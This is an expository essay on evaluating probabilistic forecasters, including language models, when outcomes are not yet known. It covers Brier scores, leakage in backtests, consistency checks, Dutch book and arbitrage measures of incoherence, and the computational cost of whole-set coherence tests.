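# Coherence and arbitrage checks as evidence of calibration when outcomes are unknown

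## Judging a forecaster before the answers are known

A probabilistic forecaster is a person or system that answers questions with probabilities. Asked whether a government will fall before June, it might say 30% rather than "no". People have long made such forecasts, for example in weather offices and betting markets, and in the last few years researchers have also asked large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to make them. The usual way to judge a forecaster is to wait until its questions resolve, meaning that each has a known true or false answer, and then compare its probabilities with the outcomes.

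Coherence checks test a forecaster before outcomes are known by comparing its answers to logically related questions. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a forecaster that assigns 60% to a Democratic win and 60% to a Republican win in the same presidential election. These probabilities add up to more than 100%, so the error is visible before election day, and someone who bet against both forecasts would make money whoever won.

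Interest in such checks has grown because language models have become good at ordinary forecasting. *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, published by the Forecasting Research Institute in July 2026, reports that several AI systems are statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters (the people with the best forecasting records) on the institute's ongoing test. The comparison is loose because the institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and extrapolates from there. In September 2026 an AI system won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal forecasting tournament, for the first time, according to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. The Cup's questions all resolved by September, so the win doesn't show whether the same skill carries over to questions that resolve in 2050 or never.

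### What a resolved question makes possible

Accuracy is the closeness of forecasts to outcomes, and the usual measure of it is the Brier score. Take the difference between the stated probability *p* and the outcome *o* (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), square it, and average over all N questions:

Brier score = (1/N) · Σ (*p* − *o*)²

*Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (Li, Li and Cong, 2026) gives the example of two forecasters that assign probabilities of 55% and 95% to the same event. Counting right and wrong guesses treats them alike because both lean towards "yes". The Brier score, where lower is better, distinguishes them. If the event happens, they score 0.45² = 0.2025 and 0.05² = 0.0025. If it doesn't, they score 0.3025 and 0.9025. A forecaster that answers 50% to everything scores 0.25 whatever happens, so 0.25 is a common benchmark for knowing nothing.

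It is a generous mark, though. Li and colleagues put 3,000 resolved questions from Polymarket, a betting site, to six language models without letting them search for news. On the questions that resolved on or after 30 June 2025, four Claude models scored between 0.183 and 0.192, even though three of them had training data that ran past that date and may have included some of the outcomes. A constant forecast, equal to the overall frequency of "yes" in that set, scored about 0.216. So whatever the models made of the individual questions was worth only 0.024 to 0.033. (The Claude models date from 2025, and systems with search do better.)

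A forecaster is calibrated if events happen about as often as the stated probabilities imply, so that about 70% of the events given 70% happen. The Brier score equals calibration error, minus a term for how well the forecaster separates likelier events from less likely ones, plus a term that depends only on how balanced the outcomes are. A forecaster can therefore have no calibration error and still be of little use. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, give the example of a conclave of 100 cardinals, one of whom will become pope. A forecaster who gives each cardinal 1% is perfectly calibrated. A better-informed forecaster gives 10% to each of five front-runners, including the eventual pope, and about 0.5% to everyone else. The second forecast is less well calibrated, because one in five of the front-runners becomes pope rather than the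 implied one in ten. But it is more useful, and it has a better (lower) Brier score, roughly 0.0085 against 0.0099.

### Questions that nobody can score

All of this needs outcomes, and some outcomes arrive too late to help. The Good Judgment Project, the best-known human forecasting tournament, resolved about 500 questions in four years, according to *The best forecasters agree with themselves*, a post by FutureSearch, which builds forecasting systems. Those were mostly questions whose answers people could wait for. A model that makes a twenty-year forecast will be long out of use by the time the forecast can be scored.

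Other questions may never resolve. Ask how likely a stock market crash is if the Democrats win the next election, and a Republican win leaves nothing to score. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, a blog post on the open problems of the field, adds a harder case. What people usually want to know is causal: would a Democratic win *damage* the economy? Suppose that a bad economy is what brings the Democrats to power, and that it stays bad for a while afterwards. Then a forecaster is right to expect a bad economy if the Democrats win, although the win did no harm. The causal question compares two versions of the same year and only one of them ever happens. (The Forecasting Research Institute is trying to study the difference in Freeciv, a strategy game, because there one can reload a saved game and change exactly one thing.)

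A third difficulty is that some forecasts concern latent variables, which are unobserved states of the world that must be inferred from evidence. One example is whether an anonymous source is reliable. Each time one of the source's stories turns out true or false, the probability that the source is reliable shifts, but the reliability itself is never observed directly.

### Why old questions do not fill the gap

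Backtesting avoids the wait by asking a forecaster questions from the past as though they were still open, then scoring the answers immediately. However, a language model's training text may already contain the outcomes, and this problem gets worse with longer horizons. Scoring a ten-year forecast today requires a forecast date ten years ago, and a current model, as FutureSearch put it, "would be remembering the decade rather than forecasting it".

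Instructing a model to ignore later events only partly works. In *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (2026), Li, Wang and colleagues tested this on nine models with 477 questions from Metaculus tournaments. They told each model to use only knowledge from before January 2023, then compared its scores on questions that resolved before its training cutoff (the date at which its training data end) with its scores on questions that resolved afterwards. The instruction closed 48% of the gap. Reading the models' written reasoning did not reveal the problem, because scores were just as suspiciously good when the reasoning didn't mention later events. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) describes a similar problem in economics. Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu asked a model for past values of economic variables and often got them back almost verbatim, even after telling it to respect a historical boundary.

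*Simulated Ignorance* controlled for the possibility that later questions are harder by giving two models the same questions, from the last quarter of 2024. DeepSeek-V3.2, whose training data ran past the outcomes, scored 0.136, while GPT-5.1, whose data stopped in September 2024, scored 0.204 (lower is better). General ability does not explain the difference, because GPT-5.1 was slightly better on questions that neither model could have seen. Fresher news might explain some of it, since DeepSeek-V3.2's training data also covered more of the weeks leading up to each outcome.

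A model legitimately knows more about the months near its cutoff than about later ones, so its scores can decline with distance from the cutoff even when it has no outcomes to remember. In *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, Zhang and Stadie (2026) scored five leading models only on questions that resolved after their cutoffs, and four still showed the pattern that auditors take as a sign of leaked answers. They also prove that scores alone, however many are collected, cannot separate memory from skill. Even partial memory can improve scores substantially. If a half-remembered outcome pulls a forecast halfway towards the truth, the squared error falls to a quarter, which is three quarters of the improvement that full memory would have given.

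Zhang and Stadie would keep backtests, arguing that one outside reference makes the leak measurable. The reference can be a precisely known training cutoff, since real skill should change smoothly there and a sudden jump in scores indicates memory. It can also be a comparable model that never saw the outcomes. This seems right for recent questions, but a ten-year question would need a second model whose training stopped ten years ago, and no such model is comparable to a current one.

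A forecaster tested on past questions can also get answers from sources other than memory. In their *Pitfalls* paper, Paleka and colleagues give the example of a 2021 question, "Will Queen Elizabeth live to be 100?" A forecaster that knows the question is being scored in 2025 can infer that the answer is "no" without knowing anything about her health, because she would have turned 100 in 2026 and nobody could have confirmed a "yes" by 2025. Search results can also reveal later events, even when restricted by date. A search for "wuhan" limited to pages from before December 2018 prominently returned the city's virology institute, which became famous only with the pandemic.

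### Coherence without calibration, and the reverse

A forecaster's answers can be checked for coherence before any outcomes are known. A set of probabilities is coherent if a single probability distribution could have produced them all. This is stricter than it may look. FutureSearch describes an agent that answers 50% to everything as perfectly consistent (and useless). That is true for a question and its negation, but not for three candidates competing for one office, because their chances add up to 150%.

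Coherence does not guarantee calibration. Suppose a forecaster is certain that the government will fall in May, that an early election will follow in July, and that the opposition will win it. It gives 100% to each event and to all three together, and 0% to the negation of each. These probabilities are coherent because a distribution with all its weight on this one course of events produces them. If the government instead survives the year and no early election takes place, every one of these forecasts is wrong, and the forecaster's Brier score on these questions is 1, the worst possible.

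A forecaster can also be calibrated without being coherent. Suppose a statement A has a prior probability of 50%, and a forecaster has two signals about it. Each signal is right 70% of the time, and their errors are independent. The forecaster answers "A?" from the first signal alone and "not A?" from the second alone, giving 70% when the signal favours the statement in question and 30% when it does not.

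| First signal favours | Second signal favours | How often | Answer to "A?" | Answer to "not A?" | A is in fact true |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | 29% | 70% | 30% | 84% of the time |
| A | not A | 21% | 70% | 70% | 50% |
| not A | A | 21% | 30% | 30% | 50% |
| not A | not A | 29% | 30% | 70% | 16% |

When the forecaster gives A a 70% probability, A turns out true 70% of the time. Its 30% answers and its answers about "not A" are also perfectly calibrated. Yet on 42% of occasions the signals behind the two answers disagree, and the probabilities for A and "not A" add up to 140% or 60% instead of the required 100%.

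A forecaster can be calibrated and still incoherent because calibration averages over every occasion on which it states the same probability, including some where 70% was too low and others where it was too high. Coherence concerns the answers given on a single occasion. When the two signals conflict, they cancel out, and the correct answer to both questions is 50%. The incoherence shows that each answer left some information unused. Combining the signals would lower the forecaster's Brier score from 0.21 to about 0.18.

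### The origin of consistency testing for forecasters

The idea of testing language-model forecasters this way goes back to *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023). Software engineers already used a related technique, metamorphic testing, which looks for violations of a logical relation across several runs of a program. Fluri and colleagues wanted a way to evaluate systems that are better at a task than any person who might grade them. They reasoned that people who cannot tell whether a single answer is correct can often still tell that several answers are inconsistent. For example, someone who knows nothing about football can see that a model giving Argentina a 50% chance of winning the 2026 World Cup must also give it at least a 50% chance of surviving the group stage.

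The tester picks questions whose relation a person can verify, such as that one event implies another, and works out how the true answers must then be related. If the model's answers break that relation even once, at least one of them is wrong, although the test does not show which.

Chess suits this kind of test because programs play far better than humans, and no person can say what the exact value of a difficult position is. Fluri and colleagues tested Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine that rates positions from −1 (a loss) to 1 (a win). The rating should stay the same after a player makes the only legal move, and when a board without pawns or castling is rotated or reflected. Leela nearly always passed these checks. The rating shifted by more than 0.25 in fewer than one in a thousand of 400,000 forced-move positions, and in 0.6% of 200,000 pawnless positions after a rotation or reflection.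 But in one position from a master-level game, Leela's estimate of Black's chance of winning fell from 68% to 0% after the move it had recommended. Letting the engine search eight times as many positions reduced failures only by a factor of three to seven.

The researchers wrote 380 forecasting questions in 1,220 variants and tested OpenAI's then-current GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 on them. The checks covered negations, paraphrases, quantities that can only move one way over time (the 100-metre world record cannot get slower), and Bayes' rule, which links the conditional probabilities of two events. The researchers scored each violation from 0 to 1 by how far the answers failed the check, and called scores above 0.2 strong. GPT-4 strongly violated the negation check on 10.9% of pairs and Bayes' rule on 58.8% of question sets; for GPT-3.5-turbo the figures were 52.6% and 68.6%. A version of the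 paraphrase test that repeated the identical question suggested that random variation between runs accounted for less than a fifth of the strong violations. A third task concerned bail, where nobody can check a prediction of reoffending if the suspect stays in jail. In 78 of 1,560 cases, GPT-3.5-turbo refused a suspect bail but approved it after the researchers made the criminal record worse.

These models are now old, and FutureSearch reports that current forecasting agents rarely fail the simple logical checks outright. The more lasting question is what a failure proves. Fluri and colleagues concluded that the language models' forecasts were "inherently unreliable". In chess, inconsistency proves error, because a position has one true value and two different ratings cannot both match it. Inconsistency between probabilities is weaker evidence of error. The forecaster with two signals would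 strongly violate the negation check 42% of the time, yet a user who read only its answers about A would still get perfectly calibrated forecasts. The violation does show that no single body of evidence supports both numbers.

They were more careful about what passing shows, and wrote that "finding nothing does not mean an absence of bugs". FutureSearch makes a stronger claim, calling consistency "the best signal available today" of which agents to trust when horizons are too long to grade. If a forecaster can fail these tests and still be calibrated, or pass them all while certain of a false story, it is unclear how much we can learn from either result about the truth of its forecasts.

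## How betting losses reveal and measure incoherence

One can treat a forecaster's probabilities as prices. If the forecaster gives an event 30%, a ticket that pays $1 when the event happens costs 30 cents, and the forecaster has to buy or sell tickets at that price. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* gives the example of someone who assigns 51% to a statement and 51% to its negation. That person will pay $1.02 for the two tickets, but exactly one of them will pay out $1, so they lose two cents whatever happens.

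A Dutch book is a set of bets, placed at the forecaster's own odds, that loses the forecaster money in every possible outcome. Bruno de Finetti proved in the 1930s that a Dutch book exists if and only if the forecasts are incoherent. A tester can therefore check for incoherence by looking for a guaranteed profit, and can use the size of that profit to measure how incoherent the forecasts are.

### De Finetti's theorem

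The exact statement needs some notation. A forecaster gives probabilities *p*₁, …, *p*ₙ to n events. These events divide the future into atoms, the finest possible outcomes that they distinguish. Two unrelated events have four atoms (both happen, only one happens, only the other happens, neither happens), while an event and its negation have two. For each atom, write 1 for every event that is true in it and 0 for every event that is false. This list of ones and zeros is the outcome vector *v*. A bettor chooses a stake *b*ᵢ for each event, positive to buy tickets and negative to sell them, and gains

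Gain = Σ *b*ᵢ (*v*ᵢ − *p*ᵢ)

A Dutch book is a choice of stakes that makes this gain positive in every atom. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026), a paper on testing AI systems with theorems from decision theory, states de Finetti's result that no Dutch book exists against a finite set of probabilities if and only if some probability distribution over the atoms produces all of them. Philosophers sometimes split this result into two theorems, as *The Mathematics of Dutch Book Arguments* (2013) explains. The Dutch Book Theorem is that incoherent forecasts are open to a Dutch book, and the Converse Dutch Book Theorem is that coherent ones are not.

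Conversely, suppose the forecast is coherent, so that some distribution over the atoms produces it. Under that distribution, the average value of *v*ᵢ is *p*ᵢ, because *p*ᵢ is the total probability of the atoms in which event i is true. The average gain is then Σ *b*ᵢ (*p*ᵢ − *p*ᵢ) = 0 for any stakes. A gain that was positive in every atom could not average zero, so no Dutch book exists.

A forecast for an event A and its negation can be plotted as a point, with the probability of A on the horizontal axis and the probability of not-A on the vertical axis. The two possible outcomes are the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1). A coherent forecast is an average of these vectors, weighted by the probability of each outcome, so the coherent forecasts fill the line segment between them. The forecast (0.6, 0.6) lies off this segment, so it is incoherent. If instead one event E implies another event F, the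 possible outcomes are (0, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), and the coherent forecasts fill the triangle between them. In general, the coherent forecasts fill the convex hull of the outcome vectors, which is the smallest shape without dents that contains them all.

An incoherent forecast *p* lies outside the hull. Let *q* be the point of the hull nearest to *p*, and let *S* be the flat surface through *q* at right angles to the line from *p* to *q*. No point of the hull lies on the same side of *S* as *p*, since otherwise some point of the hull would be nearer to *p* than *q* is. Therefore (*v* − *q*)·(*q* − *p*) ≥ 0 for every outcome vector *v*.

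This inequality supplies the bets. Let the stakes be *b* = *q* − *p*, so that the bettor buys tickets on events whose probability is too low and sells tickets on those whose probability is too high. The gain is

(*q* − *p*)·(*v* − *p*) = (*q* − *p*)·(*v* − *q*) + |*q* − *p*|² ≥ |*q* − *p*|²

and this is positive whatever happens. Against the forecast (0.6, 0.6), the nearest coherent point is (0.5, 0.5), so the bettor sells a tenth of a ticket on A and a tenth of a ticket on not-A. The sales bring in 12 cents, and the bettor pays out 10 cents whichever event occurs. The profit of 0.02 equals the squared distance between the two points, 0.1² + 0.1².

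### A forecaster that never bets

A language model that answers a question has not offered to bet on its answer, so it cannot lose money if its answers are incoherent. Philosophers raised a similar objection to betting arguments about people. Joyce (1998), in *A Nonpragmatic Vindication of Probabilism*, quotes Ralph Kennedy and Charles Chihara, who argued that a sure loss of money has no bearing on whether the beliefs behind it are true. Brian Skyrms thought the bets dramatized a deeper fault, which is that someone with incoherent probabilities values the same payoff differently depending on how it is described. Joyce agrees but finds this insufficient, because it identifies a fault in the person's preferences without explaining what is wrong with the beliefs.

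His answer replaces money with accuracy. For every incoherent forecast there is a coherent forecast that is more accurate in every possible outcome. De Finetti had already proved this for squared error, the quantity that the Brier score averages, and the proof takes one line from the inequality above:

|*v* − *p*|² = |*v* − *q*|² + |*q* − *p*|² + 2(*v* − *q*)·(*q* − *p*) ≥ |*v* − *q*|² + |*q* − *p*|²

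The left side is the summed squared error of the original forecast, and |*v* − *q*|² is the error of the nearest coherent forecast. So moving an incoherent forecast to the nearest coherent one lowers the summed squared error in every outcome, by at least the squared distance moved. A forecaster that gives 0.6 to A and 0.6 to not-A has an error of 0.4² + 0.6² = 0.52 whether or not A happens. Changing both to 0.5 lowers the error to 0.50. In Joyce's example, someone gives 0.6 to a statement and 0.2 to its negation. Changing these to 0.7 and 0.3 lowers the summed error from 0.20 to 0.18 if the statement is true, and from 1.00 to 0.98 if it is false.

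The improvement can exceed the squared distance. *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules* (Predd, Osherson and colleagues, 2007) considers a forecaster that gives 0.95 to an event E and 0.55 to an event F, although F happens whenever E does. The nearest coherent forecast gives both events 0.75, at a squared distance of 0.08.

| What happens | Error with 0.95 and 0.55 | Error with 0.75 and 0.75 | Improvement |
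|---|---|---|---|
| E and F | 0.205 | 0.125 | 0.08 |
| F only | 1.105 | 0.625 | 0.48 |
| Neither | 1.205 | 1.125 | 0.08 |

This argument doesn't require anyone to bet, but it does depend on how one measures accuracy. If the penalty were the absolute difference between probability and outcome instead of the squared difference, the forecasts (0.6, 0.6) and (0.5, 0.5) would both have a total penalty of 1.0 whatever happened, and no coherent forecast would beat (0.6, 0.6) in both outcomes.

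Predd and colleagues give a reason to reject the unsquared penalty. Someone who believes an event has a 60% chance expects a penalty of 0.48 for saying 60% but only 0.47 for saying 65%, so this penalty rewards exaggeration. With squared error, the same exaggeration raises the expected penalty from 0.24 to 0.2425. A scoring rule is proper if a forecaster can minimise its expected penalty only by stating the probability it holds. Predd and colleagues prove the accuracy theorem for every continuous proper scoring rule, assuming, among other things, that the total penalty is the sum of the penalties for each question. *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Domination Results for Proper Scoring Rules* (2021) adds that later proofs need much weaker assumptions. Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane (2014), in *Dominating countably many forecasts*, show that for a large class of such rules, avoiding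 this kind of guaranteed inferiority is equivalent to coherence in its original sense.

Joyce could not assume that a rational person cares about one particular score, so he still had to argue that any reasonable measure of the accuracy of beliefs would give this result. People who evaluate forecasters mostly avoid this hard philosophical problem because they have already chosen the Brier score or another proper rule. By that standard, an incoherent forecaster needlessly loses accuracy.

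The theorem compares an incoherent forecast only with certain coherent ones near it, so it does not rank different forecasters. A coherent forecast further away may be much worse. If A happens, a forecaster that gave 0.9 to A and 0.3 to not-A has a summed error of 0.10, while a coherent forecaster that gave 0.5 to each has an error of 0.50. A coherent forecaster can still make large errors, because the theorem guarantees only that no single alternative would have been at least as accurate in every outcome. This is true even of the forecaster in the previous section that was certain of a false story.

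### How much error a violation proves

The true probabilities of the events are coherent, so they lie in the hull, and no point of the hull is nearer to the stated forecast than *q*. The distance from a forecast to the coherent set is therefore a lower bound on its distance from the true probabilities. If a forecaster gives A and not-A 0.6 each, the true probabilities are *t* and 1 − *t* for some *t*, so at least one of the stated numbers is off by at least 0.1.

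This bound also applies to the Brier score. If *t* is now the full list of true probabilities, the expected summed squared error of a forecast *p* is the error that even a forecaster who stated *t* would have, because the outcomes are uncertain, plus the squared distance |*p* − *t*|². The second part is avoidable in principle, and it is at least as large as the squared distance from *p* to the coherent set. For (0.6, 0.6), that minimum is 0.02 over two questions, or 0.01 on the Brier score. This is at least 30% of the margin by which the Claude models beat a constant forecast in Li, Li and Cong's test on Polymarket questions.

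How much of a forecaster's error the bound captures depends on the kind of mistake. The forecaster from the previous section answers "A?" and "not A?" from two different signals. When the signals conflict, the nearest coherent forecast (50% for both) is also the correct one, and moving to it would improve the Brier score by 0.04 in those cases, or about 0.017 averaged over all cases. When the signals agree, the forecaster is underconfident because it uses only one signal for each answer. This worsens its Brier score by about another 0.012 averaged over all cases, but coherence checks can't detect the error because the two answers are coherent.

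A large violation therefore implies a large error, but a violation of zero does not show that the error is small. The bound applies even if single events have no true probabilities. The outcome vector that eventually occurs is also a point of the hull, so the forecast is at least as far from that vector as it is from *q*.

The guarantee also covers only the sum over the questions. Suppose a forecaster replaces (0.6, 0.6) with (0.5, 0.5) and A then happens. The squared error on not-A falls from 0.36 to 0.25, but the error on A rises from 0.16 to 0.25. Anyone who needed only the probability of A would have been better off with the original, incoherent answer. Similarly, the bound shows that at least one of the two answers was off by 0.1 or more, but not which one.

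### A market whose prices move

The squared distance is one possible score for incoherence. Betting profit can also serve as a score, but only if prices move against the bettor or stakes have a limit. Otherwise, the bookmaker can lose any amount. The bettor who sold a tenth of a ticket each on A and not-A for a profit of 2 cents could have sold a thousand of each at the same prices for a profit of $200.

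Paleka and colleagues treat the forecaster's probabilities as the opening prices of a logarithmic market maker, a trading mechanism in which anyone may change a price. A trader who moves the price of an event from *p*₀ to *p*₁ earns ln *p*₁ − ln *p*₀ if the event happens, and ln(1 − *p*₁) − ln(1 − *p*₀) if it doesn't. For example, moving a price from 0.5 to 0.6 earns 0.18 if the event happens and loses 0.22 if it doesn't. The arbitrage score is the largest profit that a trader can guarantee by choosing new prices for all the questions in a check.

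Suppose the forecaster gives probability *a* to A and *b* to not-A. A trader who moves the prices to *x* and 1 − *x* earns 2 ln *x* − ln[*a*(1 − *b*)] if A happens and 2 ln(1 − *x*) − ln[(1 − *a*)*b*] if it doesn't. Raising *x* increases the profit in one case and reduces it in the other, so the guaranteed profit is largest where the two are equal. Solving for that point gives

V(*a*, *b*) = −2 ln( √(*a*(1 − *b*)) + √((1 − *a*)*b*) )

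The score is zero when *a* + *b* = 1. It is 0.010 for 0.5 and 0.6, 0.041 for 0.6 and 0.6, and 0.057 for 0.89 and 0.01.

The main reason for using logarithms is to distinguish a forecaster that gives A and not-A probabilities of 0.5 and 0.6 from one that gives them 0.89 and 0.01. Both pairs miss a total of 100% by ten percentage points, and most of the measures that Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr used in 2023 would have given them the same score. But the first pair implies odds for A of 1 to 1 from the direct answer and 2 to 3 from the answer for not-A, while the second implies odds of about 8 to 1 and 99 to 1. Someone deciding how much to spend on insurance against not-A would act very differently on the two answers in the second pair.

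The same formula works for two wordings of one question if the second answer replaces 1 − *b*. For answers of 0.7 and 0.4, Paleka and colleagues show that the trader does best by moving both prices to 0.555, for a sure profit of 0.095. The formula also works for conditional probabilities, where it compares the stated probability that two events both happen with the probability of the first multiplied by the probability of the second given the first. The market cancels a bet on a conditional question if its condition fails. For most other checks, the researchers could not get a usable formula and computed the score numerically.

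Each of these profits is also a guaranteed improvement in the logarithmic score, a proper scoring rule whose penalty is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome. Paleka and colleagues' general definition allows any proper scoring rule. With squared error, and leaving conditional questions aside, the arbitrage score equals the squared distance from the original forecast *p* to the set of coherent forecasts. Moving to the nearest coherent forecast *q* guarantees an improvement of at least |*q* − *p*|². No other forecast *r* can guarantee more, because if the outcomes occurred with the probabilities in *q*, the average improvement from moving to *r* would be |*q* − *p*|² − |*q* − *r*|².

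### Allowing for noise

A forecaster that answers the same question twice may give slightly different numbers. Paleka and colleagues point out that nobody should discard an election model because it gives a candidate 48% with one random seed and 50% with another. They count a check as failed only when the arbitrage score reaches 0.01, which is roughly the score for giving an event a probability of 50% and its negation 60%, a total of 110% instead of 100%.

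They also define a frequentist score, which compares the violation with the size of a chance error. Imagine a forecaster that simulates the future n times and reports the share of simulations in which each event happens. Its answer for an event with true probability *p* will vary with a variance of *p*(1 − *p*)/n. If it runs separate simulations for A and not-A, its two answers will rarely sum to exactly 1, and the variance of the sum is the sum of the two variances. Dividing the actual discrepancy by its expected size, and leaving n out, gives

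Frequentist score = |*a* + *b* − 1| / √( *a*(1 − *a*) + *b*(1 − *b*) + 0.001 )

The 0.001 prevents division by zero when both answers are 0 or 1. The researchers set n at 400 and tolerate discrepancies of up to 2.58 standard deviations, which chance alone would exceed about 1% of the time. This puts the threshold at 2.58/√400 = 0.129. Answers of 0.5 and 0.59 score 0.128 and just pass, while 0.5 and 0.6 score 0.143 and fail. Answers of 0.89 and 0.01 score about twice as high as 0.5 and 0.6, because an answer based on 400 simulations varies much less near 0 or 1 than near 0.5.

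Using 400 simulations is a convention that sets how strict the test is. Paleka and colleagues chose the number to match their arbitrage threshold and did not estimate how noisy any particular model is. A failure therefore does not show that the discrepancy exceeds that model's usual variation between runs. To find that out, a tester would have to ask the model the same questions repeatedly.

### Limiting the stakes

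Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, keep the prices fixed and limit the bets instead. The bettor's stakes, ignoring their signs, may add up to at most 1. The score is the largest profit per unit of stake that the bettor can guarantee:

ℓ(*p*) = max over stakes with Σ|*b*ᵢ| ≤ 1 of [ min over atoms of Σ *b*ᵢ(*v*ᵢ − *p*ᵢ) ]

This is a linear program (maximising a linear quantity under linear constraints), which standard software can solve. Andrews proposes the same score in *Revealed Rationality*. The forecasts in these tests are not for sale, so Andrews and Sarkar treat the "profit" purely as a measure of incoherence.

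They prove that the bettor's largest guaranteed gain is also a distance, equal to the smallest number ε for which some coherent forecast lies within ε of every stated probability. For fixed stakes, any distribution over the atoms implies a coherent forecast *q* and gives the bettor an average gain of Σ *b*ᵢ(*q*ᵢ − *p*ᵢ). An average cannot be lower than the lowest value in it, so the bettor's gain in the worst atom equals the average gain under the worst distribution. By the minimax theorem, the value stays the same if an opponent first picks *q* to minimize the bettor's gain and the bettor then picks the stakes. Knowing *q*, the bettor puts the whole stake on the event with the largest gap between *q*ᵢ and *p*ᵢ and gains exactly that gap. The opponent's best choice is therefore the coherent forecast whose largest gap is smallest.

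One of their examples concerns a stock's return the next day, in units of its recent standard deviation. The model gave a probability of 0.4000 to a return between −1 and 0, and 0.3833 to a return between 0 and 1. It gave 0.8167 to a return between −1 and 1, although the two parts sum to only 0.7833. The bettor buys a third of a ticket on each narrow range and sells a third of a ticket on the wide one. If the return falls in either narrow range, the bettor collects a third of a dollar on that range's ticket and pays out the same amount on the wide one. If it falls outside both, no ticket pays. Either way, the bettor keeps the difference in price, (0.8167 − 0.7833)/3 = 0.0111.

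The distance reading gives the same number. Raising the two narrow probabilities by 0.0111 each and lowering the wide one by 0.0111 makes the narrow pair's sum equal the wide probability, at about 0.8056. Any smaller adjustment would leave a gap, so at least one of the model's three probabilities was wrong by 0.0111 or more. Rounding alone cannot explain the score, because Andrews and Sarkar asked for four decimal places, and rounding at that precision can produce a score of at most 0.00005.

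The scores treat the same answers quite differently:

| Answer for A | Answer for not-A | Squared distance | Logarithmic market | Frequentist | Linear program |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.005 | 0.010 | 0.143 | 0.05 |
| 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.020 | 0.041 | 0.288 | 0.10 |
| 0.89 | 0.01 | 0.005 | 0.057 | 0.303 | 0.05 |

The linear program gives 0.05 to both pairs that miss 100% by ten points, so it has the property Paleka and colleagues objected to in earlier measures. Whether this matters depends on what the forecasts are for. An insurer pricing a rare disaster cares a great deal about the difference between 1% and 11%, and the logarithmic score reflects that. If the probability will only be multiplied by a fixed gain or loss, a ten-point error changes the expected value by the same amount anywhere on the scale. The linear-program score also has the advantage of being directly readable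 as a minimum error in percentage points.

The scores also combine differently across unrelated groups of questions. The squared distance and the logarithmic profit are sums over the groups, while the linear-program score is the largest score in any one group, because the bettor does best to put the whole stake there. A forecaster with one bad pair among a thousand therefore has the same linear-program score as a forecaster with a thousand equally bad pairs. So forecasters need to be compared on the same set of questions, and an average over many separate small sets (as Andrews and Sarkar report) is more informative than a single score for everything.

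### Small checks and whole sets

Paleka and colleagues test small groups of two to four questions, each built to obey one law of probability. A forecaster can pass every check of this kind and still be incoherent. For example, a forecaster might give each of three bills a 50% chance of passing, but give any two of them a 0% chance of both passing. The answers about any two bills are coherent, since they imply that exactly one will pass and that each is equally likely to. But the answers about all three are incoherent, because the probabilities of mutually exclusive events cannot add up to 150%.

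A bettor can exploit this only by using all six answers. The bettor sells a sixth of a ticket on each bill, for a total of 25 cents, and takes a sixth of a ticket on each of the three pairs, which are free at a price of 0%. If one bill passes, the bettor pays out a sixth of a dollar. If two pass, the bettor pays out two sixths and collects one sixth from the ticket on that pair, so the net payout is again a sixth. If all three pass, or none does, the net payout is zero. The bettor therefore makes at least 8.3 cents in every case.

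The linear program finds such combinations because it checks all the answers together. Andrews argues that it therefore tests everything that coherence implies for the data. De Finetti's theorem also holds in reverse, so if the score is zero, some probability distribution produces all the answers, and no other coherence test on them can fail. Even a long list of selected checks doesn't guarantee this unless someone proves that the list is complete.

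The argument applies only to the answers the tester has collected, and one more question may reveal a violation. Andrews and Sarkar note that adding questions can raise the score but never lower it, because the bettor can ignore the new ones. A score of zero shows only that the answers are consistent with one another, and Andrews and Sarkar leave open whether the answers correspond to anything one could call the model's beliefs. Andrews adds that the tester should give the model the same role throughout a batch of questions, since it is not clear that answers given in different roles ought to agree.

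The whole-set test can also be very slow. The time it takes to solve the linear program grows moderately (as a polynomial) with the number of events and atoms, but the number of atoms can double with every new question. Forty logically unrelated events have 2⁴⁰ atoms, about a trillion. The underlying problem, called probabilistic satisfiability, is to decide whether any distribution fits a given set of logical statements and their probabilities. It is NP-complete, which means one can check a proposed solution quickly, but nobody knows a method that finds one quickly in every case, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

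*Quantitative Logic Reasoning* (2019) explains why a proof of coherence is easy to check but hard to find. If k probabilities are coherent, some distribution produces them while giving positive probability to at most k + 1 atoms, so a short list of atoms and weights is enough to prove coherence. Finding the list is hard because the problem includes logical satisfiability, which is NP-complete, as a special case. When every probability is 1, coherence means that all the statements can be true together. *A Geometric Presentation of Probabilistic Satisfiability* (2010) reaches the same result by describing the problem in terms of all 2ⁿ assignments of true and false.

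One can often avoid writing out all the atoms. Column generation, the method that *Quantitative Logic Reasoning* describes, starts with a small set of atoms and adds new ones as the linear program needs them. Many instances are also easier than the worst case. In *Coherence of probabilistic constraints on Nash equilibria* (2022), the average time to solve batches of 100 test problems was short when the problems had very few or very many constraints, and rose sharply where about half of the problems had a solution. Nobody has proved that this pattern must hold. One can also check logically unrelated questions separately, because one can always combine coherent answers to them into a coherent whole.

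*A Polynomial-time Fragment of Epistemic Probabilistic Argumentation (Technical Report)* (2018) proves that, in general, no moderately long list of simple checks can replace the whole-set test, assuming that NP-complete problems have no fast solution. Once the questions may combine two or more basic statements, the number of linear constraints needed to guarantee coherence grows faster than any polynomial in the number of statements. Any manageable list of linear checks will therefore miss some incoherent forecasts.

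Andrews and Sarkar avoid this difficulty by designing the questions themselves. They divide a stock's daily return into four ranges, which gives four atoms and 14 events for one day, and 256 atoms for four days. They know every logical relation between the events because they built the events from these ranges. This let them apply the test to returns two, five and ten years ahead, where it again revealed incoherence.

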